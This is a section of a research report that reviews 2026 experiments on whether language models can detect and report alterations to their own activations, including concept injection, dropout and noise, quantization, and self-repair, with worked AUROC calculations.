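Researchers seldom know exactly what causes a model's mistakes or where in the network the cause lies, so they have little to check its self-reports against. If they cause the fault themselves, by changing the model's activations while it reads a prompt, they know what changed, where and by how much. The prompt stays the same, so the model cannot learn of the change from the text. Sham trials, in which the researchers change nothing, show how often the model reports a change anyway.

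The AUROC of a yes-or-no report then depends on only two numbers. Let H be the share of altered trials in which the model reports a change, and F the share of sham trials in which it does. An altered trial ranks above a sham trial only if the model answered yes in the first and no in the second, and ties count as half:

AUROC = H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = ½ + ½(H − F)

A model that reports a change every time catches every real one, but H and F are both 1 and its AUROC is 0.5.

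### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, introduced the best-known test of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter sends the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies.
2. The experimenter subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The remaining pattern, v, stands for bread.
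3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. In injection trials, the experimenter adds the pattern to the activations at one layer, meaning one of the many processing steps that the network applies in order. The activations h become h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The model never reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection, though this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

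If those successes were its only "yes" answers, its AUROC would be 0.60. A "yes" would then be very informative, but if half of all trials contained an injection, a "no" would lower the probability of one only from 50% to 44% (0.4 / 0.9).

It matters whether the model reports detecting a thought before or after it writes the injected concept's name, because the injection also makes the model more likely to write that word. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state with the word "amphitheaters", noticed how odd that was and changed its answer. Anyone reading the response could have made the same inference. In another trial, where the injected concept was ocean, the model replied that it detected no thought and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected the text without producing a correct self-report.

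Lindsey checked several other explanations. Injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they did not create a general bias towards yes. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked after a "no", which suggests that it was not reporting a thought just to get a chance to talk about the concept. Random patterns worked less well than concepts, and the model noticed only nine in 100 even when they were injected at a much greater strength.

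The result depended on telling the model what might happen. When Lindsey just asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write that word, without mentioning injection. Opus 4.1 tended to say it had not. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended and explain why. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended partly on the earlier activations.

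### Something is wrong, but what?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's best rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model reported a thought in sham trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these trials and Llama 50.

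When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent relation to the injected concept. They appeared about 12 words into the response, while correct names could take more than 40. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, detection hardly changed, but at many layers the injected word appeared much less often. This suggests that the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content, and that continuing the injection gradually pushes them towards the right word.

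Some of the detections may reflect a bias towards answering yes. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections best, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at that setting, but at many other layers the model was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

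Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection. In every trial of Lindsey's test, the model either runs normally or has its activations altered, so it could do well by reporting anything unusual, even if it can't tell that the change is in itself. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often reported injections in these trials too.

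In a further test, the models chose between three answers: a change to the text, a change to their activations, or no change. Llama scored close to chance and favoured the answer about activations, while Qwen preferred "no change". Gemma-3-27B, which had largely passed the ordinary test, also failed this one. A trace was present and affected the models' reports, but the reports did not identify it correctly.

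Despite this objection, the original result still meets this report's definition of introspection. Injection and sham trials have exactly the same text, so a difference in the answers must come from the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own state as a state. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activations exceed a threshold. It could be very accurate without monitoring itself in their sense. Such a program could still help a user who wants a warning, though less so if an odd prompt also sets it off.

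### How an injection changes the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the simplest explanation of these detections, that some concepts happen to push the model towards the word "yes", could explain only part of the effect in Gemma-3-27B. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two patterns triggered detection, and so did subtracting it. If only a push in one direction mattered, subtracting the difference should have had the opposite effect to adding it.

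The researchers traced the rest of the effect to two groups of features. One group promotes the answer "no" by default. The other group, a very large number of features that each respond weakly to certain disturbances, together suppresses the first. When the researchers returned the main "no" features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on mostly different features in later layers, which fits the wrong guesses about apples.

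Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default when it does not recognise a name, but Gemma's default here is to report that nothing is wrong. Gemma therefore gives the same answer when a fault activates too few of the disturbance features as when there is no fault.

Gemma's original version, trained only to predict text, reported injections about as often in sham trials as in real ones. The ability to tell the two apart appeared after further training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each training stage, it first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses did not produce it.

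Further training can also hide the ability. Removing the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. The researchers then used 400 concepts to train a single fixed pattern to add to Gemma's activations. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms. One small addition is unlikely to have taught Gemma to detect injections from scratch, so the model probably had a weak form of the ability already.

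### Random disturbances

A random change avoids the problem that an injected concept makes the model write about that concept. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used two kinds. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation. Dropout sets each activation to 0 with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. An activation a then keeps its average value:

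p × 0 + (1 − p) × a / (1 − p) = a

The researchers applied one of these changes while a model read one of two sentences, then asked it which one they had disturbed. All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, reached at least about 80% accuracy when the change was strong enough, and most reached 100%. When asked about the sentences' topics instead, the models still answered over 95% correctly across a range of strengths, even though the right answer was often the undisturbed sentence. This suggests that they did not pick disturbed sentences simply because those attracted their attention.

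When given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model reported a change in more than 12.6% of sham trials. At the highest strengths that still let the models answer simple questions, most reported a change in at least 66% of dropout trials and 96% of noise trials. The models found it much harder to say which kind of change had occurred. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate at identifying both kinds as the changes got stronger.

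Dropout can be compared with the optical blind spot because it removes information, and most of these models could report the removal. But dropout removes random pieces of activity that is normally complete, leaving an irregular pattern that undisturbed sentences do not have, whereas the optic disc never sends a signal.

### Ferrara's test of eight open models

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, drew the opposite conclusion from over 78,000 measurements on eight open models, which came from seven families and had between 0.5 and 15 billion weights. Ferrara gave each model an ordinary benchmark question, such as a problem in arithmetic or science, and altered the model's activations at layer 16. Before answering the question, the model was asked whether its computation had changed and how confident it was.

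Ferrara compared the reports with three controls:

- *Sham trials* altered nothing.
- *Matched random changes* were meant to disturb the model's output as much as the targeted change did. A report that responded equally to both would show only that the model noticed damage.
- *An outside reader*, an unaltered copy of the model, saw only the text. Reports that did no better than this reader would be no evidence of introspection.

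No model reliably distinguished altered trials from sham trials. The most precise result comes from 11,216 pairs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often in altered trials than in sham trials, giving an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara's statistical test gives an upper bound of 0.5015 for the true value. A broader test of all eight models also gave a result at chance, but with much more uncertainty because it had only 508 pairs in total.

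Qwen answered no almost every time. In the broader test, Mistral answered yes in 95% of altered trials but also in 89.5% of sham trials, so the altered trials alone would have made it look excellent at detecting changes.

The other two controls were weaker than planned. Ferrara closely matched the disturbance from random and targeted changes only for Qwen. Mistral's random changes disturbed the output about 40% more than the targeted ones, and for the other six models Ferrara set only the size of the random change, not its effect. In the main test, the outside reader saw only the question because there was no answer to read. These weaknesses matter less because the reports did not beat the sham trials, and both controls were meant to rule out other explanations of success.

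The information was nevertheless present inside the two models. Linear probes at layer 16 identified altered trials well above the chance level of 50%, and at later layers they made no errors on 48 test cases. These are the results for both models:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's yes-or-no reports | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Accuracy of a probe at layer 16 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
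| Accuracy of a probe at layers 20 and 24 | 100% | 100% |

Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen (trained it further) to report changes of this general kind, using 400 random patterns, and then tested it on 100 new ones. The fine-tuned model correctly reported all 100 changes and denied a change in all 100 sham trials, so the test can register accurate reports when a model produces them. But the original model may not have had a usable readout that it failed to use, because the fine-tuning may have created one.

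Without that training, Qwen's confidence gave some indication of whether it had been changed, though its answers did not. In the broader test, it always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 62% after a real change and 86% in sham trials. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.647, the strongest result among eight models. Ferrara did not correct for selecting this result after the fact, although the uncertainty range stayed well above the chance level of 0.5. The change may also have made Qwen less confident about everything, in which case its lower confidence would be a sign of trouble but not a judgement about its own computation.

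Ferrara's results with random changes complicate the conclusion that models cannot report alterations. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of trials with random changes, compared with 7% of targeted trials (6 of 90) and 5% of sham trials (4 of 88). By the formula above, the AUROC for distinguishing random changes from sham trials is about 0.67. A bias towards yes could have caused this difference, but the reports clearly responded to some disturbances. Perhaps the targeted changes were too small, or of the wrong kind, to affect the reports.

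### The trace may be in the wrong place

The location of a change can matter as much as its size. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its activations while it read one of them, and asked which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0, the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when a disturbance of the same relative strength was at layer 6. Chance was 11.1%.

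Ferrara's broader test used only layer 16, so it could have missed a layer that worked. But he also tested three of the models at six depths and altered parts of the network other than the main activations, and the AUROC was still only 0.504. So the choice of layer alone can't explain why his results disagree with the other experiments. The tasks also differed. A model that compares nine sentences has eight undisturbed ones as a reference, whereas Ferrara's models had to judge a single state.

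Rubin and colleagues followed the same model through training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of its eventual training, a linear probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of this training, the probe's accuracy had risen only to 99.1%, and the model's answers were almost as accurate.

A probe of the network was right 37.2% of the time even when the weights were random, before any training. A strong disturbance spreads to later activations because later steps take earlier ones as input, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model can monitor itself. For the same reason, high accuracy on this task may not extend to reporting anything subtler.

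Information may have to reach the right layers before a model can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found evidence of this without interfering with the model during the task. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine to buy. Each character gave random weights to features such as noise and price, so the model could not infer the weights from general knowledge. It was also never trained to state them.

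Early in training, the model's choices followed the assigned weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, those correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. When the researchers removed trained layers one at a time, they found that the later version relied on information stored five or six layers earlier. A smaller model also described its preferences more accurately when they trained only its early layers. They suspect that the information has to be available before the parts of the network that put it into words.

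### Compressed models

Injections and noise come and go from one trial to the next, but many real faults last. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, studied a lasting change called quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

w′ = s × round(w / s)

Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves only 16 possible values for it, spaced a fixed step apart. Each group of neighbouring weights shares one step. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 is rounded to 0.3.

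The researchers compressed four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights had. The 8-bit versions answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit versions reported quantization more often, but others did not, and the results varied widely between compression methods.

The researchers then showed each model a response it had written and asked again. Some stroke patients become aware of their paralysis after watching themselves on video, but these models did not consistently improve. The responses contained almost no evidence of the compression. A probe that used a response to identify the 16-, 8- or 4-bit version was right just under 40% of the time, where chance is 33%. A probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect from the first compressed layer onwards.

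Training helped little unless the model could compare responses. A reader can notice that one text is worse than another without knowing how good it should have been. After training, a model shown one response from each version picked out the 4-bit one over 85% of the time, although it still confused the other two. With a single response, accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%.

Training on the internal trace worked better at first. The researchers added the same small set of extra weights to all three versions and trained those weights so that each version would report its number of bits. Every version got the same prompt, so a model could tell which version it was only from its internal state. All four models reached 100% accuracy, even on questions worded differently from those in training.

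The success did not transfer to other compression methods. When compressed with either of two methods absent from the training, the 8-bit versions reported that they were 16-bit. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept the same method but changed how many weights shared a step. Training on two methods instead of one did not solve this. The models had learned to recognise only particular patterns of rounding.

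The near-perfect probes have an advantage similar to that of the difference probes in the study of mirages. They learned from labelled examples of all three versions, whereas a compressed model has only its present state, with nothing to mark it as abnormal. Izawa and colleagues suggest a way to supply the missing comparison, which they have not tested. The model would memorise what its uncompressed state is like and report departures from it.

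A model could also correctly report that it was compressed, and to how many bits, without knowing which tasks it had become worse at, because the text from the 8-bit versions was almost indistinguishable from the original models' text.

Other training does transfer to new changes of the same kind. Macar and colleagues summarise work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. None of these concepts had appeared in training. But learning to detect injections also made the models less likely to refuse requests, so a stronger readout may have drawbacks elsewhere.

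### Self-repair

Removing part of a network does not always leave a corresponding gap in its output. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which other parts of a language model compensate after researchers remove one. Ferrara notes that a large internal change can then have only a small effect on the answer.

Suppose one part of a model normally adds 3 points to the score of the right word and a later part adds 1. Removing the first part would lower the total from 4 to 1 if the later part stayed the same. But if the removal causes the later part to add 3 points, the total falls only to 3, and the model may still choose the right word.

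If the later part draws on other information about the question, it is like a second eye that supplies what falls in the first eye's blind spot. If it only continues a familiar pattern, it is more like filling-in. The answer can look equally normal in both cases, but the model still has good grounds for it only in the first.

Self-repair also makes it hard to score a model's denial that anything is wrong. A model that reports no problem after losing a part is wrong about its internal state but may be right about its ability to do the task. Researchers therefore need to measure how the removal changed the model's answers before they count the denial as a failure to notice a fault. They also need to check whether later parts compensated, since unusual activity there could be a trace of the loss even when the answer is correct.

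### Imposed changes and missing abilities

The models in these experiments were mostly small and open. Ferrara's largest had about 15 billion weights, while Llama 3.1 405B, which detected nearly a third of injections at its best layer, has about 27 times as many. Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models he tested performed best, though capability did not predict the order of the others. Ferrara's result is therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can report. Even if a larger model passed the injection test, that would not establish what it can report, because of what the test measures.

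A missing ability usually doesn't disturb a model's normal activity the way an injected concept or burst of noise does. If a model has never learned to convert times between time zones correctly, the activations that lead to its wrong answer are the normal ones for that question, so there may be no disturbance to detect and no undisturbed state for comparison. A system could therefore be excellent at detecting interference and still be unable to identify the tasks it has always failed.

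Ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge can leave other kinds of traces, such as the activity that unfamiliar names produce in some models. A model that fails to report an injection may therefore still be able to report that it doesn't know an answer.

A closer test would remove one skill from a copy of a model, then ask the copy and the original to predict how well they would do on the same tasks. If the altered copy predicted worse results than the original, and only on tasks that needed the missing skill, general knowledge about language models could not explain the difference. The altered copy would have to make its predictions before attempting any tasks, because its mistakes could otherwise reveal the loss.
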